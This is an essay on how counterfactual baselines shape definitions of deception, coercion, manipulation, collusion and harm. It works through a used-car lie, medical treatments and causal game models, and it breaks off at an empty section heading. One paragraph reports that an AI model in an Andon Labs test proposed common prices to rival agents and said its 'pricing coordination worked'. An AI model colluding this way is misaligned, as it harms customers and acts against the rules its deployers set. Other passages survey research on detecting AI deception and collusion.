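# Counterfactual baselines in definitions of collusion, manipulation, deception and coercion

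## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is a course of events that did not happen, against which people judge what did happen. A doctor who says that a drug harmed a patient is comparing the outcome with how the patient would have fared on no drug, the usual drug or a placebo, and her verdict can change with the baseline she picks. Judgments that one agent has wronged another through deception, coercion, manipulation or collusion depend on a baseline in the same way, whether the agents are people, firms or computer programs. Everyday speech seldom states what that baseline is.

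*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) aims to formalise a philosophical definition of deception. Roughly, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. The word "cause" implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the speaker had said something different, or nothing, the listener would have believed something else.

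Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions require a situation to compare against. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still dominates the subject, called this situation the "baseline".

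Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, a manipulator influences someone's choice by bypassing or corrupting their thinking, whereas an honest persuader would give reasons. Kiener mentions researchers in El Paso who put mirrors inside the front wall of shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of their weight while buying food. One could call that manipulation, and at least one writer thinks it can become coercive. Whichever term is used, anyone who objects to the mirrors is claiming that shoppers chose differently, or by a worse process, than they would have with an ordinary cart.

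*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that collusion has no universal definition, but the word generally means secret cooperation between two or more parties at someone else's expense. The paper's classic example is firms that together set prices above the competitive level, so the baseline is a market in which the same firms compete. Software can do this too. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by the company Andon Labs in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The baseline for that claim is presumably the prices it would have got without coordinating.

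Other definitions of collusion use different baselines. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) takes a definition from earlier work by Foxabbott and colleagues, in which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. Measuring that expense again requires a baseline. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, so its baseline is a group of agents that follow those rules. If the designer permits selling agents to agree on prices without telling their customers, agents that do so are colluding relative to a competitive baseline but not relative to this one.

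### One lie about a used car

A seller offers a used car for $5,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it is good and $2,000 if it is bad. Each has probability one half, and she cannot tell which is true. The seller knows the car is bad but tells her it is good. She buys it and loses $3,000. How much did the lie harm her?

If he had said nothing, the car's expected value to her would have been ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. That is more than the price, so she would have bought it anyway and lost the same 3. The lie therefore did her no harm compared with silence. This assumes that she infers nothing from silence, and the calculation would change if she treated it as a warning. If he had told her the truth and she had believed him, she would have kept her money and ended with 0, so the lie left her 3 worse off than honesty would have.

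Or suppose the seller had never been there. The buyer's outcome then depends on where else she could have gone. With no other car for sale, she would have ended with 0, so meeting him left her 3 worse off. If a neighbour was selling a sound car, worth 10 to her, for 8, she would have gained 2, so meeting him left her 5 worse off. If the only other dealer would have talked her into an equally bad car for 6, she would have lost 4, so meeting him left her 1 better off, even though he lied. This baseline removes the sale as well as the lie, so it measures the effect of the whole encounter.

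People in this story can agree on all the facts and still reach these different figures. The same problem arises in the philosophy of causation. David Lewis, who gave the best-known theory of causes in terms of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened had something been different), held that a cause makes a difference to what would have happened without it. But "without it" is ambiguous. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it, and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Whether the theft made her ill depends on which alternative we compare it with. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop empty-handed, but she would have been just as ill if she had paid for the cake.

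Jonathan Schaffer answers that causal claims contain a hidden contrast, so that one thing *rather than another* caused the outcome. This works for the car example, where lying rather than telling the truth cost the buyer 3, but lying rather than keeping quiet cost her nothing. Both claims are true, but it is still open to argument which should determine what the seller did to her and what he owes her.

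### Computing the alternative

The car example can be worked out in one's head, but harder cases need a model. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. The flame determines how well any meat on the grill cooks, so with the knob at 3 the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and solve the equations again. This replacement, called an intervention, can change whatever the flame influences but not the flame's own causes, so the meat is now rare and the gas level is still 3.

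The used car example has four variables. The car's quality is set outside the model and is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller's statement is always "good". The buyer buys unless she hears "bad". Her payoff is the car's worth to her minus 5 if she buys, and 0 if she does not. She gains 5 when the car is good and loses 3 when it is bad, an average of 1. If we intervene on the statement to make it honest, she still gains 5 when the car is good but declines when it is bad, so her average payoff rises by 1.5 to 2.5.

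That is a fact about sales in general, though, and the buyer's complaint is about this one. To answer it one has to use what actually happened as evidence. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, follow a three-step recipe from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened ("abduction"). She lost 3, so the car was bad.
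2. Change the act ("action"). Replace the seller's equation with an honest one.
3. Recompute ("prediction"). She hears "bad", declines, and ends with 0.

So the lie cost her 3 in this sale. The seller's policy costs her nothing in a sale where the car is good, so the average over the two cases is 1.5. A court awarding damages to this buyer would use the 3, but a regulator considering a rule for all dealers may well use the 1.5.

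The model still treats the seller as a machine, but he and the buyer each take the other into account when choosing. In game theory, a policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, such as "say 'good' whether the car is good or bad". A payoff is a number for how well an agent does. Suppose the seller gets 5 if he sells and 0 if he does not. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. If the seller always says "good" and the buyer always buys, their policies are a Nash equilibrium. He already sells every time, and she would get 0 instead of an average of 1 if she stopped buying. But there is no equilibrium when the seller tells the truth and the buyer buys only when she hears "good", because a seller with a bad car would gain 5 by lying.

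This matters when the baseline is honesty. If the seller had been honest, the buyer would have kept her money, but this seller, acting in his own interests, would not have chosen to be honest. Honesty can still serve as the baseline, but it can't be defended as a prediction of what he would have done.

Hammond and colleagues define a structural causal game as a causal model in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. The decisions have no equations until the agents choose their policies. Once every agent has chosen a policy, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model and Pearl's three steps apply.

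A game can have several equilibria, so the question of what a player would have got has no single answer until someone specifies the equilibrium. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire, observing only the worker's education. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. In one kind of equilibrium, neither type goes to university, the firm hires anyway, and the worker gets 5. In another, hard workers go half the time and lazy workers never go, and the worker gets 4 on average. In a third, both types go because the firm would be too likely to reject someone without a degree, and the average is 3.5.

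### Predictive, conventional and moralised baselines

Someone has to choose an alternative before a model can compute its consequences, and people choose it on three grounds. A predictive baseline is what would probably have happened if the agent had not done the act. A conventional baseline is what is normal in similar cases, such as a trade's custom, an institution's policy or the way a machine usually works. A moralised baseline is what the agent ought to have done.

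Kiener explains that Nozick used two baselines: a "statistical" one, the normally expected course of events, and a moral one, the course that morality requires. The statistical baseline combines prediction and custom, which can differ. Suppose this seller would have said nothing if he had not lied. The predictive baseline is then silence, and the lie did no harm. Suppose also that dealers in his town normally hand over a mechanic's report. The conventional baseline is then an informed buyer, and the harm is 3. The moral baseline depends on what sellers owe buyers. If they must disclose known defects, the harm is again 3. If morality forbids lies but permits silence, the seller could have done his duty by saying nothing, so the lie is wrong but harmless.

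"Normal" has more than one meaning. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) separates statistical norms, which concern what usually happens, from prescriptive norms, which include moral rules, institutional policies and standards of proper functioning. It notes that most people may well violate a moral or legal norm. People mix the two kinds of norm in their ordinary judgements. In experiments that the paper cites, people were more likely to judge that an action caused an outcome when they thought the action was morally wrong, or when it merely broke a policy. So someone who reports in good faith what "would normally have happened" may be reporting partly what they think should have happened. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) discusses the same kinds of norm and concludes that they will not always single out one correct account of what is normal.

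The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout on the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, describes someone who proposes to rescue a drowning man if the man agrees to pay ten thousand dollars. Compared with what would happen without the rescuer, the proposal is a good offer, because the man would drown. But if the rescuer has a duty to save him for free, the proposal is a threat to withhold what he is owed. According to the handout, Wertheimer held that a similar case has no single right answer and that one simply has to choose a baseline. That may be so, but a judge deciding whether the rescued man owes the money would still have to choose one and would want a reason for the choice.

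### What makes a baseline a good one

Three tests help with the choosing. A good baseline is defensible, measurable and hard to game.

A baseline is defensible if there is a reason to compare with it other than liking the resulting verdict. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the widely held view that an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They then argue that the comparison should often be with a specific default action instead of with no action. The natural comparison is a placebo when assessing the harm a medicine causes, and standard clinical practice when assessing the harm a negligent doctor causes. In both examples, the purpose of the inquiry supplies the reason. Similarly, silence is a sensible baseline for finding out what the seller's words added, but a poor one for finding out what the buyer lost by not having the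 truth.

A baseline is measurable if someone can estimate what would have happened under it. Nobody observes the same buyer both hearing the lie and not hearing it. Richens and colleagues note that a probability involving two such incompatible situations cannot be identified from data alone and requires a causal model. Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough. Suppose a seller says "good" half the time and nothing the other half, whichever kind of car he has. Today he had a good car and said "good". He would certainly have said the same of a bad car if his speaking depends only on whether he is in a talkative mood, but certainly not if he speaks up about bad cars on exactly the days when he would keep quiet about good ones. Both mechanisms would produce identical sales records. Hammond and colleagues observe that there are typically infinitely many mechanisms behind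 a single policy, and that the counterfactual can depend on which is at work. They propose treating the agent's randomness in different situations as independent, which here gives a probability of one half that he would have called a bad car "good". This convention is reasonable, but sales records could not confirm it.

Finally, a baseline is hard to game if the agents being judged cannot easily shift it, or other people's estimate of it, in their own favour. Kiener reports an example from the philosopher David Zimmerman in which someone offers a person a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. The job is a benefit compared with unemployment, but the employer has helped to bring about that unemployment. Similarly, if the baseline is a car dealer's absence, he can shift it in his favour by buying every other lot in town, because without him buyers would then have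 no dealer there.

The tests can conflict. It is fairly easy to find out what buyers do when sellers say nothing, since many sellers say nothing. But a dealer can make silence his habit, and then each lie he tells will not count against him on a predictive baseline. A baseline of honesty is harder to game because the truth about a car does not depend on the dealer's habits. To use it, though, someone has to inspect the car, establish what the seller knew, and guess whether the buyer would have believed him.

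## Harm compared with a default action or a default outcome

Richens and colleagues start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. This account has notorious counterexamples. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) report in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the philosopher Ben Bradley thought them damaging enough that we should replace the concept of harm with better-behaved ones.

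Both papers try to repair the account with a causal model and a default. Richens and colleagues use a default action, such as giving a placebo. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of well-being that isn't tied to any particular action and below which an outcome can count as harm.

### A default action

Suppose the agent did a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. Richens and colleagues define the harm, compared with a default action a₀, as

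h(a, x, y) = Σ P(a₀ would have led to y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a₀, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have had. U is the person's utility, a number for how good a result is for her, and the probabilities come from Pearl's three steps. Because of the "max", cases in which the default would have been worse add nothing. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. For the used car, the formula again gives 3 if the default is honesty and 0 if it is silence.

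Before acting, an agent can average harm and benefit over everything that might happen. Richens and colleagues prove that

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of the act − expected utility of the default action.

In any single comparison, either the benefit or the harm is zero, so benefit minus harm equals the difference in utility. Averaging preserves this equality. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore gives harm no extra weight, and will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

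The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments result in 80% survival, but according to the paper, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

To explain the preference, Richens and colleagues build a model in which patients have three independent traits. Half are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. The only patients who die under Treatment 1 are those who are resistant and not robust. They would also have died untreated, so the treatment's harm compared with no treatment is 0. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic, including the robust, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Its benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for Treatment 1. Benefit minus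 harm is therefore 0.3 for both treatments, as the theorem requires. The harm of 0.1 depends on the traits being independent. If only patients who are not robust were allergic, Treatment 2 would harm nobody, but the survival rates in a trial would be the same.

An agent that subtracts a penalty of λ times the harm from utility scores Treatment 1 at 0.8 and Treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so it prefers Treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. They found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the drug's effect by only 2%.

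Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 in a volatile investment, and her AI assistant can multiply the investment, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because the penalty also applies to market swings that Alice had already accepted. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade if its penalty is large enough.

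*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a "counterfactual harm gap" as how much more harm an AI system expects from a decision than from a baseline decision, according to its own internal model. The paper shows that the system's behaviour limits what this gap could be.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues start with causation. The but-for test, on which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it, is too narrow for them. In their version, an act rather than some alternative causes one outcome rather than another if three things hold:

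1. The act and the outcome both occurred.
2. Switching to the alternative would have given the other outcome, perhaps while holding some further variables at the values they actually had.
3. The description of the act includes nothing superfluous.

If no variables are held fixed, the second condition is just the but-for test. The definition of harm then has these conditions:

- **H1.** The person's utility is below the default.
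- **H2.** The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** That alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have turned out worse.

An act is harmful if it meets the first two conditions, and "strictly" harmful if it meets all three. H2 matters because the default may be impossible to achieve. If the best possible surgery gives only temporary relief, the patient ends up below the default of good health, but the surgeon has not harmed her.

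### The cannonball, the golf clubs and the fence

The comparative account of harm can give a seemingly absurd result in cases of late preemption, where one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body that would have killed him had he still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the comparative account it did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the cannonball kills him, which it did not, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

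The basic formula of Richens and colleagues also gives zero harm here, so they add a version that counts only effects along chosen causal paths. In their example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. Like the earlier repair, this version keeps the backup cause, Eve, as it was in reality. It blocks the path from Alice's act to Eve's, so in the alternative where Alice doesn't rob Bob, Eve still stays idle and Bob keeps his property.

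Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the comparative account Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action, so Batman's act is compared with itself and does no harm. Beckers and colleagues make Robin's utility without the clubs the default, so his outcome is no worse than the default and condition H1 fails. Either default can change with the circumstances. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, he has a complaint. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the utilities are the same in both countries, so the verdicts differ only because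 convention sets a different default in each.

In the last case, a self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit within 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence. This injures Bob, its driver, less badly than the collision would have. Suppose his utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

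If the alternative is to do nothing, then on the comparative account the car benefited Bob by 0.5 and did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that no collision occurred. Without the fence, Bob would then have been unhurt, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would really have led to the collision. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, the modeller should add alerting him as a third option, and compared with that option the car strictly harmed him. Under the default-action formula, the harm is likewise 0 if the default is doing nothing and 0.5 if it is alerting Bob. Under both definitions, the disagreement is about whether alerting him was a real option, which neither definition settles.

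### The allergic patient and the drowning soldier

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, anyone who performs that action counts as harming no one. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her original illness. They say the doctor clearly harmed her, but if following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero.

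Richens and colleagues answer that they never called default actions harmless. An action is trivially harmless compared with itself, but someone who asks whether the drug hurt this patient wants a comparison with no drug, which does show harm. This seems to me the right reading of the formula, but it means that the doctor's lawyer and the patient's lawyer can each choose their own default and both compute the harm correctly.

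Choosing which causal paths to block gives the modeller still more freedom, which Beckers and colleagues also criticise. Richens and colleagues discuss two stories with identical causal models. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, she shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. Richens and colleagues block the path through the other thief in the robbery, and so find harm, but leave the path through the torturer open in the shooting, and so find none. Their reason is that Alice shot Bob because of what the torturer would otherwise do, which is sensible but depends on her motives, and these are not in the model.

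Richens and colleagues give counterexamples of their own. In one, a soldier is drowning, and his officer can swim out to him or stay on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the same step that gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack, a rescue would have succeeded, so H2 is satisfied. H1 is satisfied too, because the default must be high enough for the fatal shot to count as harm. H3 doesn't rule the case out, since the soldier would have been no worse off with a rescue attempt. The definition therefore wrongly implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

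In another of their cases, Bob has $1, Alice steals K dollars from him, and Eve gives him K dollars, so he ends with $1. If the default is $1, H1 fails and the theft counts as harming nobody. Counting it as a harm of K would require a default of at least 1 + K, so Bob's default would rise with the amount Alice chose to steal. This problem arises because the victim's default utility applies to everyone who affects him, whereas a default action can be set for each agent separately.

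### Leaving the default open

Neither paper gives a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues compare harm with the effect of a medical treatment, which researchers always measure against another treatment that they must specify. They think the question "was this harmful?" is likewise incomplete without a default. Beckers and colleagues think the default depends on too many factors for a general rule, and that reasonable people can disagree about it. For example, people who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising him may agree on every causal fact and differ only about the default. Both groups regard this flexibility as a strength.

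The freedom to choose the default is useful for finding out what people disagree about, as with Bob and the car's manufacturer. It is less useful to a judge who has to decide between them. It also weakens the evidence for the definitions, because agreement with intuition about golf clubs or tips means little if an author can pick the default after seeing which verdict sounds right. Cases in which no sensible default gives the right answer, such as the soldier and the stolen money, are better tests. These two cases are stronger evidence against the default utility than against the default action, partly because users of the default action can also choose the paths.

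### How much harm?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn their definition into a number. If the act rather than an alternative caused outcome o rather than o′, and d is the default utility, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and the harm of the act is the largest such figure over all the alternatives. Suppose a 20% tip is customary on a $100 bill, but Alice has only $5 in cash and no way to get more. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, because $5 was the most he could have got. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

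With being cured as the default, this method gives a harm of 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2, instead of 0 and 10%. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, four fifths would have survived on Treatment 2, which makes 16%. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, including the deaths of patients whom the disease would have killed, so all 20% count as harm. Richens and colleagues object that people normally call a drug harmful only if the patient would have done better without it, and otherwise just call it less effective. Their objection has some force, because by this measure Treatment 1 would have harmed nobody before Treatment 2 existed.

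Beckers and colleagues reply that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, though half the patients die. By Beckers and colleagues' own method, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46% of patients. But Richens and colleagues do not recommend minimising harm alone. With their penalty for harm, weighted by λ, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 scores higher when λ is below 3.

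The choice of default utility can also reverse a recommendation. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her (utility 1) or, with a small probability p, kills her (utility 0). If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is better. If she has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication is better.

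Harm and benefit need not have the same default either. If guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a gift in that range neither harms nor benefits the child.

Adding up harms across people requires further choices. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, so killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms no one. This works only if the patients' default includes dying of their illnesses, because if their default is staying alive, sparing Billy harms five people. Beckers and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty when a policy disproportionately harms an identifiable group. Such a group could be as small as one person, so the penalty would protect Billy more directly.

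### Objections from statisticians

The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, oppose any use of counterfactual harm in medical decisions and call the approach "dangerously misguided". They see no reason to care about the outcome a patient would have had on the treatment she did not get, since nobody can observe it.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment that has lower expected utility than no treatment for patients with her known features. Experiments can measure interventionist harm. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that if policy-makers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, more people will generally die. With λ at 4, for example, the penalised score favours no treatment over Treatment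 2, and 50 of every 100 patients die instead of 20.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. When harm and benefit have equal weight, only the difference between them matters, and by the theorem of Richens and colleagues this equals the difference in expected utility, so the approaches agree. In the expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues accordingly treat the dispute as one about λ, which the critics set to zero.

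The critics' case is strong for someone choosing a treatment for future patients but weaker for someone judging a past act. A family can't learn whether Treatment 2 killed their father from survival rates that are the same for both treatments. Sarvet and Stensrud respond that, on one interpretation of American malpractice law, a doctor is liable only if the patient would certainly have lived without the doctor's act, and that experimental probabilities can establish this certainty. But this response covers only cases with no real uncertainty, which are presumably rare.

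Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, use a simpler example to argue against giving harm extra weight. Someone must fire at himself with either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. He should obviously choose the second. But if the first gun is the default and the two spins are independent, switching has a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance of saving him and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of killing him when he would otherwise have lived. If he weighs harm more than 1.2 times as heavily as benefit, he should keep the more dangerous gun.

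One proposed remedy is to treat each gun's outcome as a matter of chance instead of a fixed fact about the person. Under this approach, a survival chance of 5/6 is compared with one of 6/7, and switching does no harm. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also drops the assumption that everything is determined in advance, and offers an account of counterfactuals intended as a compromise between Pearl's and Dawid's.

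*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the extra weight by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. In this example, 6/7 of arrested people would avoid rearrest if the judge required cash bail, and 5/6 would if the judge released them without it, and preferring release no longer looks foolish. The paper concedes that such weights make little sense in Russian roulette and says they suit costly decisions. However, a judge could reach the same preference without counterfactuals by counting the burden of bail as an ordinary cost.

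### Preferences that go in a circle

A further problem appears when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
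| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1/2 are cured with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3) | 1/6 are cured without side effects (rank 6) |

Between half and two thirds of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between half and two thirds would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that adopts each new treatment because it benefits at least as many patients as it harms will switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

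Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare expected utilities, which can never rank treatments in a circle. But the ranking still depends on the choice of utilities. They show that assigning suitable utilities to the six outcomes can produce any order of the three treatments.

The circle also depends on two features that a definition of harm can avoid. First, the hospital counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse they do, whereas the formula of Richens and colleagues counts both. Second, the hospital changes its default from no treatment in the first comparison to strong antibiotics in the second. If no treatment remains the default throughout, each option gets a single score, so the options can be ranked by score and no circle can form.

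*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with decisions repeated over time, still compares actions in pairs, but it counts harm only when the action that does better on average leaves a particular person worse off than the other action would have. The average results therefore determine the baseline, which gives the modeller less room to choose a convenient one. But averages contain no information about what anyone was owed or had reason to expect, so the definition cannot distinguish the American waiter from the European one.

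## What the other agents do in the counterfactual

Richens and colleagues state their main definition of harm for a single agent making a single choice. The definition is harder to apply to a lie, a threat or a price-fixing pact, because each works through the choices of other people. If we replace the lie with the truth, we also have to say what the listener would have done on hearing it. The model has no ready-made equation for her response, because she chooses her own policy.

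### Five ways to fill in the buyer's response

In the used-car case, the buyer pays 5 for a car worth either 10 or 2 to her. The seller always says "good", she always buys, and she gains 1 on average. Suppose the seller had been honest instead.

The simplest option is to keep the buyer's action fixed. She bought the car, so in the counterfactual she hears "bad", buys it anyway and still loses 3. On this baseline no lie could make her worse off, because a seller's words affect her payoff only by affecting what she does. Fixing her action is therefore useless for judging deception, though it does help isolate the direct effects of an act, such as a dent the seller puts in the door.

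Another option is to keep her policy fixed, so that she applies her old rule to the new statement. If her rule is to buy unless she hears "bad", honesty saves her 3. If her rule is to ignore what sellers say, she buys the bad car whatever he says, so his lie changes nothing. Both kinds of buyer behave identically as long as every seller says "good", so we can't tell from sales records whether the lie cost her 3 or nothing.

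We can also let the buyer respond optimally. If she knew that sellers were honest, she would buy only good cars, and her expected payoff would be 2.5 per encounter, compared with 1 now. This is true whichever rule she started with.

A more thorough option is to solve the whole game again, letting the seller choose too. He will go back to lying unless something changes his incentives, so suppose a court fines him for calling a bad car good. A sale is worth 5 to him. With a fine of 3, he still gains 2 from a successful lie, so he keeps lying and the buyer still gets 1. With a fine of 6, he would lose 1 even if the lie succeeded, so he has no reason to lie and the buyer can get 2.5.

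Finally, if the buyer is a learning program, we can retrain it against an honest seller. A program that ignores talk will buy some cars described as "bad", find that they are bad, and learn to decline them, so its average payoff rises from 1 towards 2.5. A program that starts out refusing every car may never learn what the words mean. The answer therefore depends on the learning method, the starting point and the length of training. Hammond and colleagues leave these details out of their causal games. They point to settable systems, a kind of model that includes the procedure agents use to pick their actions.

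| In the alternative, the buyer ... | Payoff if this car is bad | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| repeats her action | −3 | 1 |
| keeps ignoring what sellers say | −3 | 1 |
| keeps her rule of declining when she hears "bad" | 0 | 2.5 |
| knows that the seller is honest and responds optimally | 0 | 2.5 |
| plays a new game with a fine of 6 for lying | 0 or −3 | 2.5 or 1 |
| ignores talk at first but relearns | −3 at first, later 0 | rises from 1 towards 2.5 |

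Fixed policies seem right for a complaint about one sale, because the buyer could not have known that this seller would be honest this once. Buyers should be allowed to adapt if the question is how much an honest trade would be worth to them.

Holding the other agents' policies fixed sometimes gives the same result as letting them adapt. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, study a game in which a signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9, either defends or retreats. A target then decides whether to attack, and wants to attack only the weak. Weak signallers bluff by defending. The paper's deception check holds the target's policy fixed, which it lists as a simplifying assumption. The assumption is harmless in this game because the target's best policy is to attack only those who retreat, whether the signallers are honest or the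 weak ones bluff. Bluffs are too rare to make attacking defenders worthwhile. If most signallers were weak, a target facing constant bluffs would do better to attack those who defend, and it would be a mistake to make the signallers honest in the counterfactual while leaving the target's policy unchanged.

### Interventions before and after agents choose policies

Hammond and colleagues build this distinction into their causal games. A *post-policy* intervention changes something after the agents have chosen their policies, so they don't adapt. A *pre-policy* intervention changes something the agents know about when they choose, so they respond to it. Each variable in the game is paired with a "mechanism" variable, which represents the rule that generates it. A post-policy intervention sets the ordinary variable, such as what the seller says today. A pre-policy intervention sets the mechanism,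 such as the seller's policy, and the other agents' policies can depend on it. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference lies in what the agents know, not in the order of events.

This can matter a lot in their job-market game, where a job is worth 5 to the worker and university costs the worker 1.5 on average. Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing. In equilibria where the firm already hires every graduate, the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm never meets a graduate, so its policy towards graduates could be anything. If it would reject them, the worker gets −1.5.

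Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this. The firm then learns nothing about a worker from a degree, so it hires everyone, and the worker gets 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25 on average. If the firm didn't know about the lottery, the worker would get between 1.75 and 4.25, depending on the equilibrium and on how the firm would treat applicants it never expected to see.

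In real cases, only some agents know about a change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework so that each agent adapts only to the interventions it can see. The paper also proves that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. If a car dealer turns honest and tells only his regular customers, a regular expects 2.5, while a passing stranger who ignores sales talk still expects 1. A secret price pact has the same structure, because its members know about it and their customers do not. To find what would have happened without the pact, we would let the members choose again but keep the customers' policies fixed, so that customers respond to lower prices as they always have.

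### When there are several equilibria

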